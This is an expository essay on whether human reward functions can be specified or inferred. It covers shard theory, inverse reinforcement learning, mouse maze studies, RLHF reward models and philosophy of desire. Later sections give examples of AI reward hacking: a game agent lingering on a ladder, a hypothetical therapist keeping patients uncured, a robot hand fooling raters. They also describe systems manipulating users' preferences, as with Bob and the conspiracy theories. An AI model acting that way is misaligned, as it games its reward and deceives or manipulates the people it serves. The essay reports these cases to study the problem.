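Researchers disagree about how many innate reward signals natural selection left in humans. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that a few simple ones are enough to produce human values. In their *shard theory*, when a toddler tastes juice, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. At first the toddler grabs a pouch in view. Later, having learned more about the world, the child looks for juice in the next room. The juice shard is the bundle of learned tendencies that becomes active when juice seems within reach. According to the theory, adult concerns such as friendship and honesty are larger bundles that formed in the same way.

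Turner's main argument starts from the problem that Byrnes's learned predictors are meant to solve. Genes can build a detector for sugar, because human tongues are all much alike, but they can't build one for a learned concept such as being respected.

Byrnes agrees about the difficulty but still expects many specific signals. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, agrees in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suspects that evolution built many different training signals for different parts of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development, so that together they work like a school curriculum.

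One argument for this view comes from comparing species. Asterisk's essay suggests that beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks, and that young squirrels pay special attention to acorns, although the parts of the brain that do the learning have much the same structure in squirrels as in humans. If those parts are alike, something else has to explain why squirrels bury nuts and people gossip. Different bodies and surroundings could explain some of the difference, but squirrels also inherit something very specific. When the zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone on a bare floor and fed them liquid food, they tried to bury their first nuts in the floor. However, they may have inherited a sequence of movements and not a reward.

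The human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. It has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it can hold about 6.2 billion bits of information. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and recording even one bit about each would take about 16,000 times as much space. Most of the brain's wiring must therefore come from learning and general rules of growth.

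Rewards need much less space in the genome than wiring does. Selection appears to have preserved perhaps a tenth of the genome, or 620 million bits. A thousand reward signals at a generous 10,000 bits each would use ten million bits, which is less than 2% of that. So the genome's size is no reason to expect a short list of rewards. This calculation doesn't affect Turner's argument, because extra space wouldn't help genes locate a concept that doesn't exist yet.

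The variety of cell types in the mouse hypothalamus and brainstem is only weak evidence for many reward signals, because those regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones. Switching on particular cells and testing whether the animal likes it is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this and found cells for loneliness and for company, which supports Byrnes and Marblestone's view. But the loneliness cells responded largely to touch, which is the kind of simple signal that Turner says genes can specify.

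Some innate biases show up only when an animal learns. In the 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys, which weren't afraid of snakes, a video of another monkey reacting in terror to a toy snake. The monkeys that watched it became afraid of snakes. When the researchers edited the video so that the other monkey seemed terrified of flowers, the viewers didn't become afraid of them. A theory with only a few simple rewards has to add this bias, and a modeller who tested monkeys at birth would miss it.

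People with Williams syndrome are missing about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, and from early childhood they are unusually drawn to strangers. This is easier to explain if the attraction of company has its own innate mechanism, which a small genetic change can disturb. However, the syndrome also causes learning difficulties, so the missing genes might affect sociability indirectly.

On balance, the evidence suggests that humans have more than a handful of innate reward signals, each responding to something fairly crude. If so, a written human reward function would be long but would not include concepts like friendship.

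### Whether a reward evolved for its use

All these explanations start with a reward and work back to an advantage it might once have given. *Biological welfare economics* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) claims that natural selection shaped every human emotion for the sole purpose of increasing reproductive success. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of thinking, which they called the *adaptationist programme*. They complained that their colleagues treated any use they could think of for a trait as an explanation of it, and replaced each story that failed with another. A trait can also arise by chance or as a by-product of something else. Men have nipples, for example, because women need them and male and female embryos develop from the same plan.

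Samuelson and Swinkels give an example of the danger in a footnote. They write that moths seem to have a utility for flying towards light, presumably because it helped them meet other moths. In 2024 Samuel Fabian, Yash Sondhi and colleagues filmed insects around lamps with high-speed cameras and found that they were turning their backs to the light, not steering towards it. At night the sky is usually brighter than the ground, so this reflex keeps an insect upright, but near a lamp it sends the insect round in circles. If so, the moths need no reward for light, and there was no preference for the story about meeting other moths to explain.

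The simulation results are also too easy to explain. Kanagawa and Doya expected movement to carry a penalty because it uses energy. When some runs produced a reward instead, they suggested that the reward helps newborns explore. Both explanations are sensible, but they would have had a good reason for either result.

A much more convincing test is to compare many species and see whether a trait follows the way of life it supposedly serves. The taste for sugar passes this test. Cats can't taste sweetness, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues traced this to a broken gene for the sweet receptor. Several other meat-eaters, including sea lions, have lost the same gene independently. Hummingbirds descend from birds that had lost it, but they live on nectar, and their receptor for savoury tastes evolved to respond to sugar. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern. No comparable studies exist for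 pride or the wish for status, which are hard to measure in other animals.

Some researchers think people evolved to enjoy music because singing with others held groups together. The psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake", a by-product that stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. If Pinker is right, music has no entry of its own in the innate reward function, and a modeller who added one because music could have been useful would count the same rewards twice.

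## Inferring a person's reward function from behaviour

Evolutionary arguments can suggest why people find sugar or company rewarding, but not how much reward a particular person gets from either. To find that out, an observer could watch what the person does and infer the reward function from it. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped that solving it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find out what an animal is maximising.

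### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even a complete record of perfect behaviour doesn't identify a unique reward function. For example, if a reward function gives 0 to everything, every way of living earns the same total, so whatever the person does is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero function, but we have no reason to think that people's real reward functions favour their behaviour by a wide margin.

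Other wrong answers are harder to spot. Suppose a man can be in the living room or the kitchen, and at each step he either stays where he is or walks to the other room. He gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, where the ice cream is, and γ is 0.9. Now attach an arbitrary number Φ (phi), called a *potential*, to each room, and change the reward for going from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

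With a potential of 10 for the living room and 0 for the kitchen, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the living room | 0 | −1 |
| Walk to the kitchen | 1 | −9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Walk back to the living room | 0 | 9 |

His best plan is still to go to the kitchen and stay there, even though the new rewards seem to describe someone who hates going to the kitchen and loves leaving it. Staying in the kitchen for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If he starts in the living room, walking to the kitchen and staying there is therefore worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, while staying in the living room for ever is worth −10. If he is already in the kitchen, staying is worth 10, and leaving and coming straight back is worth 9. Along any route, he gains each room's potential when he arrives and loses it when he moves on, so the only potential that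 affects the total is that of his starting room, which he can't change.

In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding a potential in this way never changes the best behaviour. Apart from rescaling the rewards, it is the only kind of change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

The homeostatic theory has the same ambiguity. If we use drive as the potential, the reward for reducing drive becomes a small penalty at every step for being in need, equal to (1 − γ) times the remaining drive. An animal that enjoys relief and one that only suffers from need would therefore behave identically.

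Real choices also vary from one occasion to the next, which gives an observer more to go on. In the usual model, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

If the values are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A is worth 1 more, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, 88%. An observer can use these frequencies to estimate how much more the person values A. But a potential changes the value of every action in a room by the same amount, so it doesn't change the frequencies.

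*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how to get round this problem for people who choose in this noisy way. It helps to observe the same reward function under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. If γ falls to 0.5 in the kitchen example, the original rewards still send the man to the kitchen. With the new rewards he stays in the living room, because staying is now worth −2, while walking to the kitchen and remaining there is worth −8. An experimenter can't make him less patient, but a task with a 44% chance of ending at each step would have the same effect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general terms how combining several tasks or kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity.

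### Reward or irrationality

These methods assume that people choose well or make random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

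Suppose a man always chooses ice cream over soup. Each row of this table explains his choices perfectly:

| What he finds rewarding | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Ice cream 10, soup 0 | He takes whatever gives the most reward |
| Ice cream −10, soup 0 | He takes whatever gives the least reward |
| Nothing | He takes ice cream by reflex |
| 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He takes whatever gives the most reward now |

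In general, a perfect maximiser of R behaves just like a perfect minimiser of −R. More observation helped in the kitchen, but it doesn't help here, because these explanations can predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. They still imply different ways to help him. If the second row is correct, for example, a good friend would hide the ice cream.

The maximiser and the minimiser are about equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Flipping the sign of both adds only a few symbols to the program.

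The reflex explanation may even be simpler than the true one. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million symbols long. No explanation can be much shorter than this, since any explanation could serve as a program for the behaviour. The reflex explanation is hardly any longer, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If details like this add 50,000 symbols, the sensible explanation is longer than the reflex explanation.

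This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The result also depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. But the problem of the minimiser, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is enough to show that a preference for simplicity can't separate reward from irrationality.

Assumptions about people can narrow down which reward functions plausibly explain their behaviour. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the possibility that they are minimising their reward. If we also assume that the same rewards explain their choices in many different situations, rewards tailored to each act become much less plausible. Everyone makes such assumptions about other people. When a man walks into a glass door, we don't infer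 that he wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself, but they hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could help researchers infer their reward function. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. These reward functions are opposites, but both lead her to call, so researchers would need to know whether she was thinking about the cards or his confidence to tell them apart. Brain recordings might provide similar evidence about real people, but only if researchers know what the signals mean.

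Shared assumptions are least reliable for the choices that people themselves find hard to interpret. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any workable model will be partly wrong. An observer who mistakes a bias for a deliberate choice will include the bias in the inferred reward function.

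### Lunch at noon and nothing at one

The properties that make human reward hard to write down also make it harder to infer. Suppose we know only that a woman ate a sandwich at noon and refused an identical one at one o'clock. She may have been full. A friend may have invited her for a walk, which she preferred to a second sandwich. She may have permanently stopped liking these sandwiches, perhaps because of a medicine she had just started. Or one of her choices may have been a mistake. She might have wrongly thought the second sandwich was stale, or she might dislike egg and have thought the first one was cheese.

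If not eating is worth 0, these rewards would fit:

| Explanation | Sandwich at noon | Sandwich at one | If offered one at noon tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was full | 5 | −1 | Eats it |
| She had a better offer | 5 | 5 (the walk is worth 8) | Eats it |
| Her taste changed | 5 | −1 | Refuses it |
| Refusing was a mistake | 5 | 5 | Eats it |
| Eating was a mistake | −1 | −1 | Refuses it |

Watching her tomorrow would rule out some of these explanations but not all. To test whether she was full, we could offer her a second sandwich at one o'clock again, this time with no friend around. But she may refuse because she still thinks the sandwiches are stale, and if she makes the same mistake every day, we can't distinguish it from a preference by watching her.

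The walk shows how each property of reward adds to the problem. Because company and food are different kinds of reward, her choice shows only that the walk was worth more than the sandwich, not how much more or whether she would also have skipped her first lunch for it. Because reward may depend on context, the invitation might have lowered the sandwich's reward from 5 to 2. And because tastes change, the answer might change during each extra day of testing.

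Most people would guess that she was full, and they would probably be right. They know that she ate an hour ago and that tastes rarely change that quickly. Modest assumptions like these make inference possible. A program that instead assumed a fixed reward and random errors would infer from one acceptance and one refusal that she is indifferent to sandwiches, which is wrong under every explanation in the table.

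### Mice in a labyrinth

Some newer methods allow the reward to vary. Researchers have tested several of them on recordings of mice moving freely for seven hours around a dark labyrinth with 127 positions. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published the recordings in 2021. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had plenty to drink beforehand and no water in the labyrinth.

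Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at position s and time t as a weighted sum of fixed maps:

reward = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s)

Each map u gives every position a number, and the weights α change gradually. Suppose the water port scores 1 on a "water" map and 0 on a "home" map. If the water weight falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the home weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the port's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.3, although neither map has changed. This is state augmentation with hidden inputs, since nobody measures the weights and the program has to infer them along with the maps.

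Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 similar journeys by the thirsty mice and tested it on 40 more. Two maps were enough, one that rewarded the water port and one that rewarded the entrance, which led home. For the other mice they found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many positions in the labyrinth. In both groups the model predicted new journeys far better than two methods with a fixed reward, though the researchers plot the improvement without giving a number for it.

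The inferred reward for water fell during a journey, and one suggested explanation is that the mice were becoming less thirsty and more tired. But home became more rewarding than water after only about six seconds, which seems too soon for either. A simpler explanation is that the port gave no more water for 90 seconds after a drink, so the mice had no reason to stay. If so, the change in inferred reward came from how the labyrinth worked rather than from a change in what the mice wanted.

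*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses the same recordings of mice with rewards that switch abruptly instead of changing gradually. It also finds two sets of rewards for each group, and its method predicts their behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' method does. This suggests that mice switch goals suddenly, but part of the newer method's advantage probably comes from a better way of calculating rewards, because in a simulated test it was already better when both methods had only one set of rewards.

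*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines switching with memory in a method called SWIRL. The chance of switching depends on where the mouse is, and the reward for a position can depend on where the mouse was just before. The study used 238 recordings of the ten thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, whereas the earlier studies used selected journeys of about 20 steps. The method produced three reward maps, for water, home and exploring. In exploring mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while for a mouse arriving from elsewhere it was 0.7. This fits the 90-second rule well.

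Both additions improved predictions on the 20% of recordings that Ke and colleagues had set aside, though they again plot the gain without stating its size. They also tried the method on simulated animals whose true rewards they knew. Every version with several maps predicted behaviour better than a single fixed reward, but only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards accurately. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right rewards.

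Ke and colleagues also analysed 159 recordings of mice wandering around an empty arena, to predict whether a mouse would next sniff, groom, run and so on. They found five maps, but adding memory, by letting reward depend on the previous behaviour, made predictions worse. The correlation between the inferred rewards and dopamine in the striatum ranged from 0.04 for one map to 0.48 for another. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for the same kind of data. These figures are hard to interpret, because dopamine tracks prediction errors more closely than reward, so even the correct reward function might not match it well.

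Doing this for a person would be much harder. Ashwood and colleagues needed over a hundred journeys, and note that a single decision may reveal nothing about which goal is active. A person can go to far more than 127 places and rarely repeats a journey a hundred times for the same reasons. Ke and colleagues also assume that the mice behave optimally for whichever map is active. That may be reasonable for mice that have learned a maze, but applied to people, it would mean interpreting every consistent mistake as something the person finds rewarding.

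### When a means looks like an end

A person queues for ice cream because they want the ice cream, but an observer could easily think, wrongly, that they enjoy queueing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing reward with learned value in this way can have terrible results.

The example has three states, which we can think of as waiting on a bench, standing in a queue and eating an ice cream. Waiting gives a reward of 0, queueing gives −1 and eating gives a large reward M. Someone on the bench who tries to join the queue succeeds at each step with a small probability ε, because the ice cream van rarely comes. Someone in the queue can stay there or move on to the ice cream. After eating it, they go back to the bench.

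Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A person who always moves on spends an average of 100 steps on the bench, one in the queue and one eating. They get a reward of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best they can do. The worst they can do is join the queue and stay there for ever, which gives a reward of −1 per step.

Now suppose a machine learns this person's rewards correctly, except that it assigns queueing +1 instead of −1. With these rewards, staying in the queue earns 1 per step, while the sensible plan earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. If the machine ran the person's life, it would therefore keep them in the queue for ever, which is the worst possible outcome. The same happens with any queueing reward above about 0.2, only a hundredth of the reward for the ice cream.

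Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion as β (beta) in

inferred reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where a state's value includes the rewards that the person can expect after it. In this example, being in the queue is worth about 18.6 more than being on the bench, because an ice cream is only a step away. With a β of just over 0.06, the machine already prefers to queue for ever.

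Confusion of this kind is likely whenever a machine learns from people's comparisons. Suppose someone compares two short clips, one of a person joining the queue and one of the same person staying on the bench, and prefers the first because they know the ice cream comes next. The standard learning method treats this preference as a judgement of only the rewards within each clip, so it assigns a reward to queueing itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips show single steps from the same starting point, and there are enough of them to connect all the states, the method learns the value of each state in place of its reward. With longer clips it learns a mixture of the two.

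Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program that had learned its rewards from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands obsessively. It has learned from professional therapists that resisting the urge for a minute is good, so it gets its patients to do this repeatedly but never cures them, because a cured patient provides no more reward.

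The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example. For the result to be this bad, it must be hard to get the real reward often, and there must be an unpleasant or useless step towards it that the machine can repeat or prolong. Many human goals meet these conditions, but not all. If people could eat an ice cream at every step, even a confused machine would rate staying in the queue as a poor plan.

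Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. The problem comes from rewarding closeness to a goal rather than progress towards it. If the machine treated value as a potential, it would reward joining the queue but give nothing extra for staying there, and the best plan would not change.

This is a serious problem for recovering a reward function in Butlin's sense, because most of what people visibly pursue has learned value. A machine that watched someone save for retirement might infer that money is rewarding in itself and keep them saving for the rest of their life. Telling means from ends is difficult partly because some means eventually become ends for people, if Rigoli is right about the rats that kept pressing for a cue after the sugar had lost its appeal.

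### Reward models for language models

Chatbot training is the most widespread attempt to use people's choices to infer what they want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose the better of two answers to the same question. A program called a *reward model* learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

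The standard reward model uses the formula above for noisy choices, with an answer's score in place of the value. This assumes that each rater has a score in mind for each answer, that all raters have the same scores, and that they make only random errors. It also assumes that the score depends only on the question and the answer, and not on the rater's mood, purpose or expectations.

Suppose 100 people compare a brief answer to a medical question with a detailed one, and 60 choose the brief one. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the brief answer 0.41 higher, since ln(60/40) is 0.41. The difference would be the same whether 60 of the raters were nurses who always want brevity and 40 were patients who always want detail, or all 100 were nearly indifferent and would each choose the brief answer six times in ten. A chatbot that always gives brief answers would fail 40% of its users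 every time in the first case, but hardly anyone would mind in the second. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the 0.41 more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

The missing context can also vary within one person. A nurse may want brief answers at work and detailed ones when their own child is ill. The reward model then learns an average of the two preferences, just as a program that ignored hunger would average how much a person wants a sandwich at noon and at one o'clock.

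Pooling also ignores how strongly people feel. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when context is hidden from a standard reward model, it in effect ranks answers by how often they win comparisons. Suppose 100 raters always choose the answer they prefer. The brief answer is slightly better for 60 of them (+1) but dangerously incomplete for the other 40 (−10). Its average effect is −3.4, but it wins 60% of its comparisons.

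One remedy is to give each user their own weights. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed treating each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic reward functions, which the program learns from many people. It then needs only about ten answers from a new user to estimate that person's weights. People preferred the personalised responses to the default ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. This has the same form as the mouse maps, except that a person's weights stay fixed. The method can therefore represent how a nurse's preferences differ from a patient's, but not how the nurse's preferences change after work.

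Raters may also be wrong about what they are rating. In an early experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped it and gave it good ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting each rating to what the rater *believed* had happened. In their model, a rating is the sum, over all the features that a rater cares about, of

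(how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater likes the feature)

If a rater gives the robot a score of 10 because they believe it grasped the ball, the 10 counts as reward for grasping, and the robot gets no reward for hovering in front of the ball.

This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a rater believes that every answer they see is both correct and well written, and gives each one 10. Correctness could be worth 10 and style nothing, or the reverse, or 5 each. If they then give 7 to an answer they believe is correct but badly written, correctness must be worth 7 and style 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs cover, in this sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

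The method requires knowing what the raters believe. Lang and Forré admit that nobody can specify these beliefs exactly, but show that a looser model works if it is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

Marklund and Van Roy's 2024 proposal for separating goals from beliefs has a similar drawback. It treats a rater's choice between clips as depending partly on what the rater expects to happen next, which would stop a machine from mistaking a desire for ice cream for a desire to queue. But the machine then has to infer what the rater expects, and it can't do that from the choice alone. A rater who prefers the clip of someone joining the queue may expect that person to get an ice cream, or may like queuing itself.

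## Whether a person's reward function describes their good

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and wrote down a woman's complete reward function. They could then score every life open to her by how much reward it would bring. They would still have to ask whether the highest-scoring life would be good for her.

An AI might learn a set of values from a person in order to help them. Butlin's test for any such set is whether a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Hedonists think it is pleasure, desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Butlin uses a typical objective list as a rough check, without assuming that the theory behind it is true. The list contains pleasure, happiness, the experience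 of beauty, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities.

### What a high-reward life would contain

A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little injury or illness. It would also include good relationships if, as Butlin supposes, people need real friends and relatives to get much reward from company. Butlin expects such a life to be happy, and thinks knowledge, achievement and skill are the goods it is most likely to lack. But if progress in learning is itself rewarding, as Schmidhuber and Oudeyer proposed, it would include some of these too.

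But learning progress is a crude substitute for knowledge. Schmidhuber's formula rewards any fall in prediction error, so the woman could earn as much reward by memorising bus timetables as by studying medicine. The reward also stops once she has mastered something, so as a surgeon she would get none for performing a familiar operation well. Other people's approval is also a doubtful substitute for virtue, since anyone who seems kind can earn it.

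The assumption about friendship matters most. For isolated mice, soft cloth could partly replace company. If human brains also respond to signs of company rather than company itself, a woman whose husband spent forty years pretending to love her could receive as much reward as one whose husband loved her. Most people would say the second woman had the better life.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel.

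Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of change. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could choose to leave. When the question gave no details about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, but about half the students still chose to leave the only life they had known because it wasn't real.

Whether a reward function gives life in the experience machine a high score depends on what reward is. If reward is pleasure, the machine can provide as much as anyone could want. If reward is a signal in the brain, an electrode would be enough, without any simulation of writing a novel or making a friend. Olds and Milner's rats, which pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains, came close to such a life.

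On other views of reward, life in the machine contains less of it. If pleasure is only a sign of reward, a life of simulated pleasure may contain little reward, just as a broken fuel gauge can show full when the tank is empty. If the reward from food comes from nutrients reaching the gut, imaginary ice cream gives none, although cream and sugar through a stomach tube would give a good deal. The rewards for learning could be partly genuine, because someone could learn real French from a simulated teacher.

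An innate rule can respond only to information that reaches the brain, and the machine sends the brain the same information as a friend would. So an innate social reward can't respond only to real friends, as a defender of the reward function would want. A modeller could still write "friend" into the function instead of "signs of a friend", and both versions would fit the woman's behaviour about equally well, because friends and signs of friends nearly always occur together in ordinary life. But the version with "signs of a friend" is probably closer to what her brain does, and it gives the machine a high score.

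### Whether wanting is a matter of reward

One could also defend the reward function by arguing that it describes what people want. If desire theorists are right about what makes a life good, that would connect reward to a person's good.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder linked desire to reward-based learning in 2004 and later developed the idea with Nomy Arpaly. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines it, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, then Juan wants something that the smile signifies, such as his partner's approval.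 Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, accept that desires commonly cause impulses to act, but deny that they have to.

The more popular theory is that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he passes, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. The reward theory is consistent with this, as long as the sound of a radio doesn't train him to do anything.

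The theory also gives a good answer to the experience machine. Juan wants his partner's approval, not the learning signal, so a machine that only makes his partner seem to approve leaves his desire unsatisfied. However, the theory covers learned rewards as well as innate ones. A football fan can want a team to win for its own sake, though nobody is born wanting that. So the theory supports Rigoli's broad notion of a reward function more than Butlin's innate one.

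One objection to Schroeder's theory is that it allows some very strange desires. A creature that could learn from representations of sunny days, but couldn't move or feel anything, would count as wanting sunny days. Schroeder can reply that science has to discover what desire is, just as it discovered that water is H₂O, and that the answer may be surprising.

Pober objects that the brain registers a reward when it arrives, but a desire has to exist beforehand to make someone act. Suppose Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one as an adult. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he didn't want the Milky Way, because it brought no reward. They can say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, but Pober thinks it is more natural to say that he wanted the bar. Pober therefore identifies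 desire with the reward system's *prediction* of reward.

Arpaly and Schroeder reject this because predictions are true or false and desires aren't. Pober replies that a desire and a belief can represent the same thing, such as sun in Boston tomorrow, and differ only in what a person should do about it. If the day turns out cloudy, someone who believed it would be sunny should give up the belief, but someone who wanted sun and has a weather machine should use the machine.

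If Pober is right, desire is closer to learned value than to reward, so the reward function doesn't describe what people want. This isn't always a flaw, since Homer's reward function was a better guide than his desire to whether he should buy the bar.

Addiction is a problem for both versions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire* explains that addiction seems to involve a malfunction in the reward system, which the theory uses to define desire. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that the malfunction adds a push towards the drug that isn't part of the desire for it, and that addicts are therefore less to blame. Pober counts the extra push as desire. If Pober is right, a desire theorist would have to say that an addict's next dose is good for them to the extent that they crave it, unless the theory excludes some desires.

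### Turning down a reward

People also refuse things *because* they would be rewarding. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who won't try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted. Their reward function would give the drug a high reward, but they make plans using learned value, which is low for the drug.

This may be less of a conflict than it seems, because learned value is supposed to include later rewards. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 10 today and −1 every day afterwards. The discounted total is

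10 − γ/(1 − γ)

With a daily γ of 0.9, the total is 1, and the drug is worth taking. With a γ of 0.95, the total is −9, so someone who is patient enough will refuse the drug to get more reward in the long run. The same may be true of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it, a case that Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that desires about one's own desires are usually means to something else. For example, the addict may want to lose the craving in order to keep a job.

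A better test is a drug that would bring a reward of 10 every day for life, never run out and do no harm. Many people would still refuse it. They have never taken it, so their low estimate of its value must come from other things they have learned, such as pride in their self-control. Byrnes calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that learned value doesn't match reward in a situation the learner hasn't met before. A few doses would probably correct the estimate, and these people want to avoid that correction.

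Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on the standard. A programmer who had written the reward function would see the refusal as a failure, but the person refusing sees it as good sense. We can't use the reward function to settle this, because the dispute is about whether to trust it.

Some people take medicine to remove a reward. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that heroin acts on, so heroin no longer produces a high, and disulfiram makes people feel sick when they drink alcohol. Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to match one's learned values. With disulfiram, though, the person may instead be changing what alcohol does to the body, since nausea was already unpleasant.

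These decisions are often hard to keep to. In 2011 Silvia Minozzi and colleagues reviewed 13 trials of naltrexone pills for opioid addiction. Only 28% of people stayed in treatment, and overall the pills did little better than a placebo or no medication. Results were much better in the trials where someone made sure patients took the pills. The behaviour of patients who stopped treatment would look the same whether they had changed their minds about quitting opioids or had wanted to quit all along and failed.

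### Whose score counts

If a person's reward function changes over time, the same life can score differently depending on which version is used to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

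In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he rates being shown them at −100. Once he believes them, he rates each further showing at 100. If doing nothing is rated 0, showing him the theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

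Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which ratings count, and find a problem with each.

| Ratings that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Each moment's own | Converting Bob pays off after three steps |
| The final ones | Converting Bob pays off immediately |
| The initial ones | Bob can't change his mind |
| The ones he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
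| Each moment's own, if the system never alters how his ratings develop | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Only the next moment's | Clickbait pays, though it later disappoints him |
| Those of one version of Bob, judged to be the right one | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All of them, and none may fare worse than if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

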